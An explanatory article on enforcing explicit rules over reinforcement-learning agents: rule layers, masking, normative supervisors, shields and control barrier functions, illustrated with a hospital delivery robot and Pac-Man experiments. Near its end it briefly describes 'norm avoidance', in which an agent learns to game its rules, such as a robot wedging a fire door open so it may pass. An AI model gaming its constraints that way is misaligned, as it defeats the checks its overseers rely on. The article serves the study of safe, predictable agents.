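# Enforcing explicit rules on a deployed reinforcement-learning agent so that users know how it behaves in given situations

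## What is a rule layer, and why put one on a learned agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher over time. Such agents play games, steer simulated cars and control robots. Engineers usually build them around a neural network, a large set of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. A rule layer is separate, conventional software between the network and the machinery it controls. It holds a list of explicit rules, and when one applies, it makes the agent comply, even if the network proposed something else. People who work around the agent can then, in principle, read the list and know what the agent will do in those situations.

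Hospitals already use robots to carry medicines and specimens, and *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) deals with dispatching them when they must share people and building infrastructure. Suppose engineers used reinforcement learning to train one of these robots to drive, and the hospital then added three rules. The robot must stop at a fire door until the building's control system clears it to pass, never exceed walking speed near a person, and keep right in Corridor B.

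### How the agent learns

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. For the robot, it consists of its position, its speed, and sensor readings about doors and people. An action is something the agent can do next, such as turn, slow down or stop. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, a number the designers define, such as 10 points for a finished delivery and 0 otherwise. A policy is the function the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and the learned policy is the one that training produces, before any rules are applied.

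The agent's aim in training is to maximise the discounted return, which adds up all future rewards and counts later ones for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a delivery worth 10 points counts for 8.1 now if it comes on the third step and 5.9 if it comes on the sixth. The value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If turning left leads to the three-step route and turning right to the six-step one, Q is 8.1 for left and 5.9 for right, so an agent that picks the action with the higher Q turns left. Training seldom finds the best possible policy, but *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) notes that algorithms that use neural networks usually learn a good one.

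### Why even its makers cannot say what it will do

A high score shows that the agent does its job, but not how it does it. If the reward counts only deliveries, a robot that keeps to the left wall of Corridor B gets the same reward as one that keeps to the right, so training may produce either behavior.

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) shows how badly this can defeat testing. It constructs a task with M parallel branches in which every candidate policy earns the same reward and each behaves unusually on a different branch. An auditor may name any state and learn exactly what the deployed policy would do there. After n queries, the auditor's chance of having identified the policy is at most (n + 1)/M, because a query on any branch except the one where the policy behaves unusually returns the same ordinary answer. With 1,000 branches,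 100 queries give a chance of about 10%, and a 90% chance takes at least 899 queries. Auditing can be easy if each answer reveals a good deal about the policy, even when the number of equally good policies is enormous. But an engineer cannot tell from the score alone which kind of task the hospital is.

Inspecting a network's internals is of limited help in understanding its behavior. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how a network learns. One reason is that a single parameter has no fixed meaning. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) observes that two networks with different parameters can behave alike. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Gross, Betten and Spieker trained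 networks to imitate an optimal policy rather than to learn from reward, using identical data but different random starting points. They then used a model checker, a tool that computes every state a policy can reach and how likely it is to get there. Some of the networks behaved identically but differed in which inputs mattered most. An engineer who knows which inputs matter most to a network may therefore still not know how it behaves.

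An agent may also encounter situations that never occurred in training. Spieker (2021), in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an ordinary agent of this kind still selects an action, without detecting that it lacks training for the input. If no bed ever stood across Corridor B during training, the robot will still select an action when it encounters one there.

### The rules and the states they govern

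At every step, the learned policy proposes an action. The rule layer receives the current state and the proposed action, then sends either that action or a different one to the motors. Replacing the proposed action is called an override.

Each rule pairs a condition on the state with the actions it prescribes or forbids when that condition holds. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) writes a rule as a list of conditions that must all hold, an action, and a plus or minus sign. A positive rule prescribes one action. The fire-door rule is positive because it requires the robot to stop. A negative rule forbids one or more actions. The speed rule is negative because it forbids every action that would take the robot above walking pace near a person, and the learned policy chooses among the rest. The keep-right rule is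 also negative if we read it as a ban on crossing the centre line, because the robot may still speed up, slow down or halt on its own side. A nurse who knows the rules can therefore say exactly what the robot will do at an uncleared fire door, but in Corridor B she knows only that it will not cross the centre line.

A robot-arm system in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) has a rule that is easy to predict because it is crude. When a monitored point on the arm lies inside a keep-out zone, widened by a margin of 8 cm, the software replaces the whole command with zeros. On single-arm tasks, this sets all seven parts of the command to zero, including the one for the gripper.

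The rule-governed region is the set of states in which at least one rule applies. Outside it, the layer forwards the learned policy's choice unchanged, so users are again relying on a network that nobody can interpret. How much the rules help users predict the agent therefore depends on their coverage, which can be measured in two ways. Coverage of states is the share of all possible states in which some rule applies, and coverage of steps is the share of the agent's actual steps in which some rule applies. If Corridor B accounts for 2% of the robot's possible states but lies between the pharmacy and the wards, the robot might spend 30% of its steps there. Both figures would be correct, so hospital staff learn very little from a coverage figure unless they know which kind it is.

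The gap can be large in practice. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents on each of two standard control problems, divided the states into cells, and drew up a set of rules from each agent's logged behaviour. In the easier problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the conditions in the eight rule sets together covered 193 of 256 cells, or 75.4%. In the other, swinging up a two-link pendulum, they covered 608 of 4,096, or 14.8%. A single agent's rules covered about 45% of cells in the first problem and about 5% in the second. Liu also warns that the share of steps covered rises when a policy moves into the region its own rules dominate, so high coverage in an ordinary week may be a poor guide to coverage on a day when half the corridors are closed.

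Some rules cannot be enforced at runtime, however well they are written. According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), a rule is a strong candidate only if the software can observe the relevant event before the action happens, the rule is determinate enough to apply, the intervention is tolerable in operation, and a later review would come too late. The fire-door rule does well on the first two conditions because the doors are on the robot's map. In the speed rule, "near a person" is too vague until someone specifies a distance, and even then the sensors may miss a person behind a linen trolley. A fast robot also cannot slow to walking pace the instant someone steps out of a doorway. Enforcing such a rule requires foresight, which a shield provides. A shield is a rule layer computed from a model of the environment so that a stated safety property holds over all future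 steps.

### Enforced rules and extracted rules

"The robot keeps right in Corridor B" could be an enforced rule, which the layer makes the robot follow, or an extracted rule, which an analyst wrote to summarise the robot's logs. An extracted rule only describes what the learned policy tends to do, so the robot may still do otherwise.

Tappler and colleagues worked with both kinds of rule. From agents that had learned to play Pac-Man, they extracted rules such as "the agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north". They kept a rule only if it matched the agent's recorded behaviour at least 90% of the time, which is a reasonable threshold for a description but too low for a safety guarantee. They then rotated the rule to cover the other compass directions, reasoning that walls block movement in every direction, and enforced the resulting rules by removing the forbidden moves from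 the agent's options, so nearly the same statement that had described the agent's usual behaviour now restricted what it could do.

Liu's agents show the risk of confusing a description of a learned policy with an enforced rule. The rule sets extracted from the agents overlapped substantially (0.56, where 1 means identical), but on fresh states the agents picked the same action only 51.4% of the time, which Liu found indistinguishable from chance. If a hospital retrains its robot, a description of the old policy may not predict what the new one does, but an enforced rule still applies because it doesn't depend on the network.

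*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives a better description of an agent's behaviour. For a single decision in a discrete, game-like environment, it computes the exact connected neighbourhood of states in which the agent would act the same way, along with the smallest change that would alter its choice. This is useful for debugging, but it does not constrain what the agent does.

### From software agents to learned policies

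The idea of bounding an agent with explicit rules is older than today's neural-network agents. In his essay *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Donald Norman expected the main difficulties with intelligent agents to be social rather than technical. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues built on this in the early 2000s, asking what would make software agents acceptable to the people who had to work with them. They argued that people need a guarantee that everything is under control, which requires that explicit, enforceable policy always bound an agent's autonomy and that people can keep adjusting that policy for effectiveness and safety. (By "policy" they meant a rule that people write, not the agent's own way of choosing actions, as in reinforcement learning.) The proposal doesn't require anyone to understand how the agent makes its choices, so it suits neural networks rather well.

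Computer scientists developed runtime enforcement to monitor a running program and correct it when it is about to break its specification. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys the move from ordinary programs to learning agents. It explains that a learning agent's behaviour is not known in advance and is often partly random, so engineers cannot verify its safety beforehand and have to monitor and correct its choices as it runs. Older methods stepped in only when the record of events would start to violate the specification, which may be too late for a learning agent.

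Spieker's framework sorts out where such corrections can go. The constraint model wraps the agent, with first access to what it observes and final control over what it does, and it can intervene in three places:

- It can alter the observation before the agent receives it, for instance by hiding an item that would be dangerous to use.
- It can check the chosen action and replace it with an acceptable one, without any access to the network.
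- It can reach into the agent and adjust the scores of the available actions before the agent selects one, which rules out unwanted actions from the start.

Spieker trained agents with each kind of guidance on two tasks. One was a card game with 32 possible moves at each turn, many of them illegal. The other was a grid-world puzzle in which the agent had to collect 16 different items and failed if it picked up a duplicate. Agents with any of the three kinds of guidance did better than an unguided agent on both tasks. Masking the actions worked best in the card game, and altering the observations worked best in the puzzle.

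The same arrangement has since spread to agents built on large language models. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition to check and a measure to enforce. A user can, for example, require an agent to ask for confirmation before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. *ActPlane* (2026) notes that commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ship with simple rule matching. For robots, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a dedicated layer between what the agent intends and what the machine carries out. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026), the learned controller remains the main decision maker and the layer intervenes only when a rule applies, but the rules are learned by an algorithm rather than written by a person.

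### Three separate claims

The case for a rule layer is that its rules hold while the agent runs, reduce the agent's performance only slightly, and make users trust it more. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true without the others.

In Spieker's puzzle, for example, the most successful method disguised duplicate items as walls so that the agent would learn to leave them alone. This improved performance but didn't guarantee that the agent would follow the rule against duplicates, because nothing checked its moves and it could still walk up to a disguised duplicate and collect it. An agent can also follow its rule every time and perform worse as a result. If the building's control system takes two minutes to clear each fire door and a delivery passes ten of them, the robot will obey its rule at every door and arrive twenty minutes late.

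Trust can change independently of both. A notice on the ward wall that lists the three rules may well reassure the staff, but it would reassure them just as much if the sensor that detects people were broken. The staff may also come to trust the robot less even though it follows the rules and makes almost as many deliveries, because nobody told them about the fire-door rule and they see it keep stopping for no apparent reason.

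A hospital should want calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible, meaning that people rely on the robot only as far as it is dependable in a given situation. A porter who has watched the robot keep right in Corridor B every day for a month may assume that it keeps right everywhere, and step out in Corridor C expecting it to, though no such rule applies there.

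## How does the layer decide between a rule and the learned policy?

A rule layer repeats a short routine, called the control step, while the robot is running. The outcome of each step depends on the rules, on how the layer resolves conflicts between them, and on what it does when they rule out every action. Staff cannot learn the last two from the list of rules alone.

### One control step

The layer first turns the robot's position, speed and sensor readings into simple statements, such as "fire door ahead", "door not cleared" and "person within two metres". The rules use only these statements, so if the sensors miss a person, the speed rule's condition is not met and the layer treats the corridor as empty.

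The layer then checks each rule's condition against the statements and collects the rules that apply. If several apply and they conflict, the layer has to resolve this before it chooses an action.

Finally, the layer writes a log entry, which should record the state, the rules that applied, the action the policy proposed and the action the robot took. An engineer can then find out why the robot stopped outside the pharmacy at 3 a.m., and sometimes discover that the rule that stopped it needs to be fixed.

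### Four ways to intervene

C(s) is the set of actions the rules permit in state s, π(s) is the action the learned policy would choose, and a* is the action sent to the motors.

Masking removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, the formula is

a* = argmax Q(s,a), over all a in C(s)

where "argmax" means the action that gives the highest value. Tappler and colleagues masked actions by setting their Q-values to minus infinity. Some policies produce probabilities instead, and then the layer sets the forbidden ones to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a ban on the first action, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4.

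Masking keeps as much of the learned skill as the rules allow, but the scores can be misleading. A Q-value estimates the return if the agent follows its policy from then on, which a rule layer will sometimes prevent. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, saw this in Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and dodges ghosts. They barred their agent from certain cells, but its policy still gave the highest score to moving into them. The second-best action was sometimes to stand still, so Pac-Man did that until the situation changed or a ghost caught it.

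Replacement lets the policy choose first and swaps the action if a rule forbids it:

a* = π(s) if π(s) is in C(s), and g(s) otherwise

Here g(s) is a substitute that the designers chose in advance. The robot arm that sends zeros whenever it enters a keep-out zone works this way. A user can look up the substitute, whereas a masked policy's second choice is as hard to predict as its first. However, a fixed substitute may suit the task badly.

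Projection is for continuous actions, such as a speed or a steering angle. The layer moves the proposed action to the nearest permitted one:

a* = argmin ‖b − π(s)‖², over all b in C(s)

"Argmin" means the action that gives the lowest value of the expression after it, which is the squared distance between a permitted action b and the proposed one. If the limit is 1.4 metres per second and the policy proposes 1.8, the robot drives at 1.4. The result is less obvious when a rule covers two quantities. Suppose speed in metres per second plus turning rate in radians per second may not exceed 2, and the policy proposes a speed of 1.8 and a turning rate of 1.0. The total is 0.8 too high, and the nearest permitted point takes 0.4 off each, giving 1.4 and 0.6. The robot slows down and takes the corner more widely. Which point is nearest depends on the engineers' choice of units, which users don't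 see. If the engineers express the same rule with the turning rate in degrees per second, the formula slows the robot to 1.0 metres per second and leaves the turn almost unchanged.

A fallback controller takes over for longer than one step:

a* = π(s) in normal mode, and κ(s) in fallback mode

κ (kappa) is the fallback controller, for instance a short program that brakes and waits by the right-hand wall. The layer enters fallback mode when it rejects the policy's action and leaves it only when a release condition holds, such as five seconds with nobody nearby. One rejected action can therefore change the robot's behaviour for a minute. The handover also has to come early enough for the fallback controller to keep the robot safe, which takes foresight.

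### Four situations in the hospital

Suppose the delivery robot has five actions and the same Q-values in four situations. The hospital has added a positive rule that the robot must move right when an emergency bed comes up behind it, and a few bans that matter only in the last column.

| Action | Q-value | Uncleared fire door | Person nearby | Uncleared fire door, emergency bed behind | In a fire doorway, person ahead |
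|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead at full speed | 8.1 | | forbidden | | forbidden |
| Ahead at walking pace | 7.3 | | | | forbidden |
| Move left | 6.2 | | | | forbidden |
| Move right | 5.9 | | | prescribed | forbidden |
| Stop | 5.1 | prescribed | | prescribed | forbidden |

At the fire door, the learned policy proposes full speed, but the rule requires a stop, so the robot stops. The log records an override that lost 3.0 points by the network's estimate.

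With a person nearby, the layer masks full speed and the robot continues at walking pace, which has the next highest score.

In the third situation, two positive rules prescribe different actions. The procedure that Tappler and colleagues used enforces a positive rule only when all the positive rules that apply agree on one action. If they disagree, it ignores them, masks the actions that negative rules forbid and takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. No negative rule applies here, so the robot would drive at full speed towards the uncleared fire door, when someone who knew both rules would have expected it to stop or move right. This is harmless in an experiment meant to find rules that raise a game score, but a hospital needs a precedence rule, for example that the fire door rule outranks the bed rule. Ten positive rules can clash in 45 pairs, so a single ranking of all ten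 is safer than a list of exceptions. The ranking also has to cover clashes between positive and negative rules, because the same procedure follows a lone positive rule even if a negative rule forbids the action it prescribes.

In the last situation, the robot is halfway through a fire doorway with a person just in front of it. The speed rule forbids full speed, and a rule against driving at anyone less than a metre away forbids both full speed and walking pace. The keep-right rule forbids moving left, a rule against touching door frames forbids moving right, and a rule against halting in fire doorways forbids stopping. Each rule is sensible, but together they forbid all five actions. Tappler and colleagues' software picked a random action in such cases. If each action is equally likely, the robot has a one-in-five chance of driving at the person at full speed. A default rule such as "if nothing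 else is permitted, stop" breaks the ban on halting in fire doorways, but it lets users predict what the robot will do.

A list of rules without a ranking and a default is incomplete. It leaves gaps in crowded and unusual situations, when staff most need to know what the robot will do.

### Rules that a user lays over the policy

So far engineers have written the rules in advance. *Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays* (2023) presents a system in which the person working beside the robot supplies them on the spot. The person speaks a command that follows a template, and a simple language model turns it into an if-then rule, called an overlay, in the logic-programming language Prolog. The overlay changes how likely the robot is to pick each possible next action.

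Suppose a kitchen robot's policy assigns a probability of 0.6 to fetching the milk, 0.3 to fetching a bowl and 0.1 to telling the person where the milk is. A prohibitory overlay against fetching the milk lowers the 0.6 by an amount that depends on how well the situation satisfies the rule. A transfer overlay moves probability from one action to another. If it moves all 0.6 from fetching the milk to telling the person where it is, the probability of telling them rises to 0.7. A permissive overlay raises the probability of actions that satisfy the rule.

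Overlays don't alter the network, so users can stack several and add or remove any of them without retraining. But lowering an action's probability may not rule it out. Someone who tells the robot not to fetch the milk will expect it never to do so, and it will behave that way only if the overlay reduces the probability to zero, or low enough that the robot always picks something else.

The evaluation used proof-of-concept cooking tasks, in simulation and on a physical robot. A person and the robot made breakfast together, choosing one of six kinds of oatmeal or a bowl of cereal, plus one of five microwaveable side dishes, for 35 possible meals. The case studies compared the actions the original policy would have taken with those it took under overlays and corrections, and marked when each overlay was active. They show that a person can redirect a trained robot in the middle of a task, but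 they do not measure whether that person could predict what the robot would do next.

### Exceptions and a theorem prover

Hospital rules usually have exceptions, use general terms such as "unsafe", and specify what to do once someone has broken one. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rule layer that can handle all three, and the researchers tested it more extensively in 2022. They wrote its rules, or norms, in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with what an agent must, may and must not do, and "defeasible" means that a conclusion holds only until a stronger reason overturns it.

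The normative supervisor is a form of masking. At each step it receives the state and the list of possible actions, removes those that break a norm, and passes the rest to the policy, which picks the one with the highest Q-value. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of premises, determines which actions to remove.

In the tests, the norm forbade Pac-Man from eating ghosts. Normally it earns 200 points for each ghost it eats after a "power pellet" has scared them. The policy's only actions are north, south, east, west and stop, so the supervisor needs statements that connect these actions to eating. For example, going north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach to the north. The supervisor translates the positions on the board into facts and adds the relevant connecting statements. If a scared ghost is within reach to the north, the prover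 then derives that Pac-Man must not go north. Because the ghosts wander at random, the supervisor rejects any move that could end in eating one. Neufeld and colleagues used an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts and ate an average of 1.74 per game over 1,000 games. With the supervisor, it ate an average of 0.043 per game.

A traffic example from Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, shows how the logic treats an exception. A car must not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if that is safe:

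red light ⇒ must not proceed
red light, safe ⇝ may turn right

The double arrow marks a norm that holds unless something defeats it. The wavy arrow marks a defeater, which can block a duty but cannot create one. Under two further definitions, turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

At a red light with nothing nearby, the prover first finds an argument that the car must not turn right, because turning right counts as proceeding. It then looks for counterarguments and finds the defeater. It searches for a stronger norm that would restore the ban on turning right, finds none, and drops the ban. Driving straight on remains forbidden because the defeater covers only right turns. If a cyclist is within a metre, the turn is not safe, so the defeater does not apply and the car has to wait.

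Engineers can also rank two norms directly, so that "fire door outranks emergency bed" resolves the conflict in the hospital. The prover detects that conflict even though neither rule mentions the other. Neufeld (2024) explains in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that the supervisor automatically adds the statement that the agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to stop also forbids moving right. When norms contradict each other and no ranking resolves the conflict, Neufeld and colleagues have the supervisor proceed as though no action complied.

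Exceptions to a rule can make an agent harder to predict. In one variant, Pac-Man was not allowed to eat ghosts, but once it had eaten one, it could eat as many as it liked for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, so 42 of them were allowed. Someone who knew the norms but started watching halfway through a game could not have predicted whether Pac-Man would eat the next ghost, because that depended on whether it had already eaten one.

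### When no action complies

Sometimes Pac-Man is in a passage with a scared ghost on either side. Either ghost may step into its cell, so even standing still counts as eating one. For such cases the supervisor has a "lesser evil" procedure. It takes each action in turn, assumes that the agent has a duty to perform it, and runs the prover again to see how the norms fare:

score(a) = norms applied − norms defeated

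The layer passes the highest-scoring actions to the policy, which picks among them by Q-value. The idea comes from the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila, who held that when commands conflict, one should prefer the command that conflicts with the fewest others.

The same procedure handles contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise only once the agent has broken another duty. A robot must not block a fire doorway, but if it does, it must switch on its warning light. Neufeld and colleagues gave Pac-Man the norm that if it eats a ghost, it must be standing still when it does. They then took a deadlock from the logs, with one scared ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the northwest. With this norm added, moving east or west broke two norms and standing still broke one, so the supervisor recommended standing still.

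Whenever no action complied, the supervisor saved a report with the positions of all the characters and the available moves. These reports showed that nearly every violation of the ban on eating ghosts happened when the agent was between two ghosts. The only other kind, in a dead end, occurred once in 2,000 games, and Neufeld and colleagues proved that no third kind exists under that norm. In the 2021 tests, the ghost-hunting agent ate no ghosts in 100 supervised games. In the 1,000 later games, after longer training, it ate 43, so the first 100 games had been weak evidence that the norm would always hold.

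The logs also revealed a loophole. In a "vegetarian" version, which protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man once ate that ghost without breaking any norm. Both had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the game made the ghost scared after Pac-Man had committed to the move but before determining which one ate the other. The supervisor had checked before the ghost became scared, so the norm did not apply. The researchers added a norm that kept Pac-Man away from power pellets when a ghost was near, and in the next 100 games it ate no blue ghosts. The new norm may not be the reason, though, because a better-trained agent also ate none without it in later runs of 1,000 games.

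### Counting violations

The original supervisor removed an action only if the prover could show that the norms forbade it. Neufeld found that this works for bans but fails for a duty that the agent can fulfil in more than one way. In the example game, a merchant carries wood and ore to market through country with bandits. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it there, it must negotiate. Suppose it can negotiate either by handing over its goods or by singing. The old method would turn the duty to negotiate into a duty to hand over the goods and a duty to sing. Since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each duty would forbid the action that the other requires.

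Neufeld's revised version counts the duties that an action leaves unfulfilled:

V(s,a) = number of duties in force that the prover cannot show to be fulfilled if the agent takes action a in state s

The supervisor allows only the actions with the smallest V. For a merchant under attack in a dangerous area, fighting leaves two duties unfulfilled: to stay out of the area and to negotiate. Handing over the goods or singing leaves only one unfulfilled, so the supervisor rules out fighting.

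Counting violations gives every agent a default action, but sometimes one that people would not want. In the hospital doorway, full speed breaks two rules and each of the other four actions breaks one. The policy would choose among those four, and driving at the person at walking pace has the highest Q-value. A count treats hitting someone and brushing a door frame as equally bad. It also depends on how the rules are written, because splitting a rule in two doubles its weight. Neufeld proposes weighted violations as future work, because ranking norms helps only when they contradict each other directly. The doorway rules conflict only because of where the robot and the person are. A hospital that uses such a supervisor would still have to write its own default for the doorway.

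Checking the rules can also take too long. In the Pac-Man tests, the prover needed 1.1 milliseconds on average for an ordinary step, but the lesser-evil procedure, used when no action complies, took 45.6. A robot that updates its motors every 20 milliseconds would miss two updates in that time. Neufeld addresses this with a normative filter, a table that lists the number of violations for each action under every combination of relevant statements. Building the table for the merchant took 484 milliseconds. Neufeld used the supervisor to guide training, and replacing the prover with the table cut the time for 3,000 training games from 4,542 milliseconds to 21. However, the table grows quickly as statements are added. With five actions, ten yes-or-no statements require 5,120 entries and twenty require more than five million. If the table is small enough to build, engineers could also search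 it before deployment for every combination of statements in which no action complies, and write a default for each.

Using the supervisor in training also affects what a user can expect. Neufeld penalized the agent whenever its action broke the norms. A merchant trained this way fought bandits, because fighting brought more reward than giving in and the penalty was no larger. After Neufeld added violation counts, the merchant handed over its goods. But on a map where avoiding one dangerous area meant going through two others, the same merchant chose to enter the first. Users therefore could not assume that it would enter dangerous areas only when it had no alternative.

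The supervisor's logic also cannot express deadlines, such as a duty to clear a doorway within thirty seconds. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) covers time-dependent duties, exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations by penalising violations instead of filtering actions.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, replaces the single set of norms with several advisers, each representing a different stakeholder. A reasoning engine uses their arguments to decide whether a norm applies in the current situation. The thesis also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms rather than follow them. For example, if the hospital let its robot pass an uncleared fire door whenever something was holding the door open, a robot that kept learning might start holding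 it open itself by pushing a linen trolley into the gap.

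## How can a layer enforce a rule that needs foresight?

A rule layer that checks one proposed action at a time can enforce a rule about what the robot does now, such as keeping right. It fails when the robot must act in advance to obey the rule, such as by braking in time.

### Why checking the next step is too late

Suppose Corridor B is a row of cells, and the robot's speed, from 0 to 3, is the number of cells it crosses per step. Before moving in each step, the robot can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same. The building has not cleared the fire door ahead, so the robot must not enter the door's cell.

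A robot at speed 3 still travels three cells when it brakes as hard as it can. It slows to 2 and crosses two cells, then slows to 1 and crosses one more before it stops.

If this robot is five free cells from the door and the learned policy proposes staying at speed 3, a layer that checks only the next step allows this because two free cells would remain. On the next step, even the hardest braking only slows the robot to speed 2, which carries it two cells, right up to the door. On the step after that, it cannot go slower than speed 1, so it enters the doorway. By then, no ranking of rules or default action helps, because every action breaks the rule. The mistake was holding speed when the robot was five free cells away and not yet about to break any rule.

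### Working backwards from the door

The layer therefore needs the safe set, the states from which some choice of actions can keep the robot safe indefinitely. A program can find it by working backwards from the unsafe states, here those with the robot in the doorway. It marks a state as dangerous if every available action leads to a state that is unsafe or already marked, and repeats this until it marks no new states.

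In the corridor, the first round marks speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with none or one. The second round adds speed 3 with two free cells, because the hardest braking from there leads to speed 2 with none. The third round adds nothing, so the program stops. The states it has not marked are those that satisfy

free cells ≥ v(v − 1)/2

where v is the speed. The layer then permits an action only if it leads to another state in the safe set.

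| Speed | Free cells needed to be in the safe set | Free cells needed before the layer permits a move at this speed | Free cells needed to be in the safe set on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

With five free cells, moving at speed 3 would leave only two, but the robot needs three, so the layer forbids that speed and the robot has to brake. In the last column, the floor is wet and can carry a moving robot one cell further on any step. The program has no information about when the robot will slip, so it allows for a slip on every step.

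### Shields

A rule layer built this way is called a shield. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the idea in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for reactive systems, which are software that responds continually to its surroundings. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, presented at AAAI 2018). A shield uses a safety property, which is a formal statement of what must never happen, and a model of the environment, which lists the possible results of each action.

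*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation as a game. The agent picks an action, and an opponent representing the environment picks the outcome. A state is dangerous if the opponent can force an accident from it. Solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions. The resulting shield keeps the agent out of dangerous states whatever the environment does, and forbids only actions that could lead to one.

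Such a shield treats an unlikely event the same as a likely one. If, in the model, a person can step out of any ward door at any moment, the robot has to pass every ward door slowly enough to stop, even at 3 a.m. A shield may also have to keep control for a while after it intervenes. *Shield Synthesis* describes "k-stabilizing" shields, which return control to the agent within k steps of an error, and gives an example of a property for which no finite k is enough.

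### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Like any rule layer, a shield can either mask actions so that the agent chooses only from the permitted ones (pre-shielding) or replace an action the agent has already chosen (post-shielding).

Suppose the robot is at speed 2 with four free cells, and its policy scores accelerating highest. The shield permits only holding speed or braking. If the shield gives the policy a list of these two actions, the policy takes whichever it scores higher. If the shield instead corrects the policy's choice, and its designers have set braking as the substitute, the robot brakes.

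A shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions works only with learning algorithms that accept such a list. A correcting shield, which replaces unsafe actions, works with any algorithm, but it can disturb training if engineers add it carelessly. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user choose the substitute, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. The last option disturbs the learned policy least, but it also gives a bystander the least information about what the agent will do.

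### Continuous speeds and distances

Real robots do not move in whole cells. Control engineers have two common ways to enforce foresight without listing every state.

One is to switch to a fallback controller, κ, while it can still prevent an accident:

a* = π(s) if κ could still keep the robot safe after π(s), and κ(s) otherwise

Engineers need to know only what the fallback controller κ can do, not what the best possible controller could do, but a poor one has to take over earlier. For example, if κ needs one step to react before it brakes, a robot at speed 3 needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 free cells instead of 3.

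*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same switch but trains the fallback as a second policy, which learns to make violations as unlikely as possible. This fallback can handle situations for which nobody has written a controller. But staff cannot read either policy, so when the robot switches, they know that it is trying to avoid an accident but not how it will do so.

The other way is to change the proposed action as little as possible, using a control barrier function. This is a function h(s) that measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The layer solves

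a* = argmin ‖b − π(s)‖², over all b with dh/dt ≥ −αh(s)

where dh/dt is how fast the margin changes under action b, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. This is the projection formula with a new condition on what is permitted. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot may use it up, and at zero it may not use up any more.

Suppose the robot can brake at 0.7 metres per second squared. It needs v²/1.4 metres to stop from speed v, so its margin at d metres from the door is h = d − v²/1.4. At 1.4 metres per second, the stopping distance is 1.4 metres, and holding that speed shrinks the margin by 1.4 metres per second. With α set to 1 per second, the layer lets the policy hold that speed until the margin falls to 1.4 metres, at 2.8 metres from the door. A robot still going at 1.4 metres per second when it is 2.1 metres away has to brake at 0.35 metres per second squared,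 and one 1.4 metres away has to brake at the full 0.7. The robot therefore slows down gradually, whereas a switch would let it continue at full speed and then brake hard.

Finding a valid h is the difficult part. For example, if the floor is wet and the robot can brake only half as hard as the formula assumes, the margin is too small and the robot overshoots.

### When outcomes are random

Wheels sometimes slip and sensors sometimes fail. A shield that ignores this is too optimistic, and one that expects it at every step may forbid nearly everything. Engineers can instead accept a small chance of an accident. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates the risk of each action as

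risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · m(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and m(s′) is the lowest chance of an accident that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits the actions whose risk is no higher than a threshold δ (delta). If there are none, it permits the least risky ones. Engineers usually count only accidents within a fixed number of steps, because anything that has a small chance of happening at every step will happen sooner or later.

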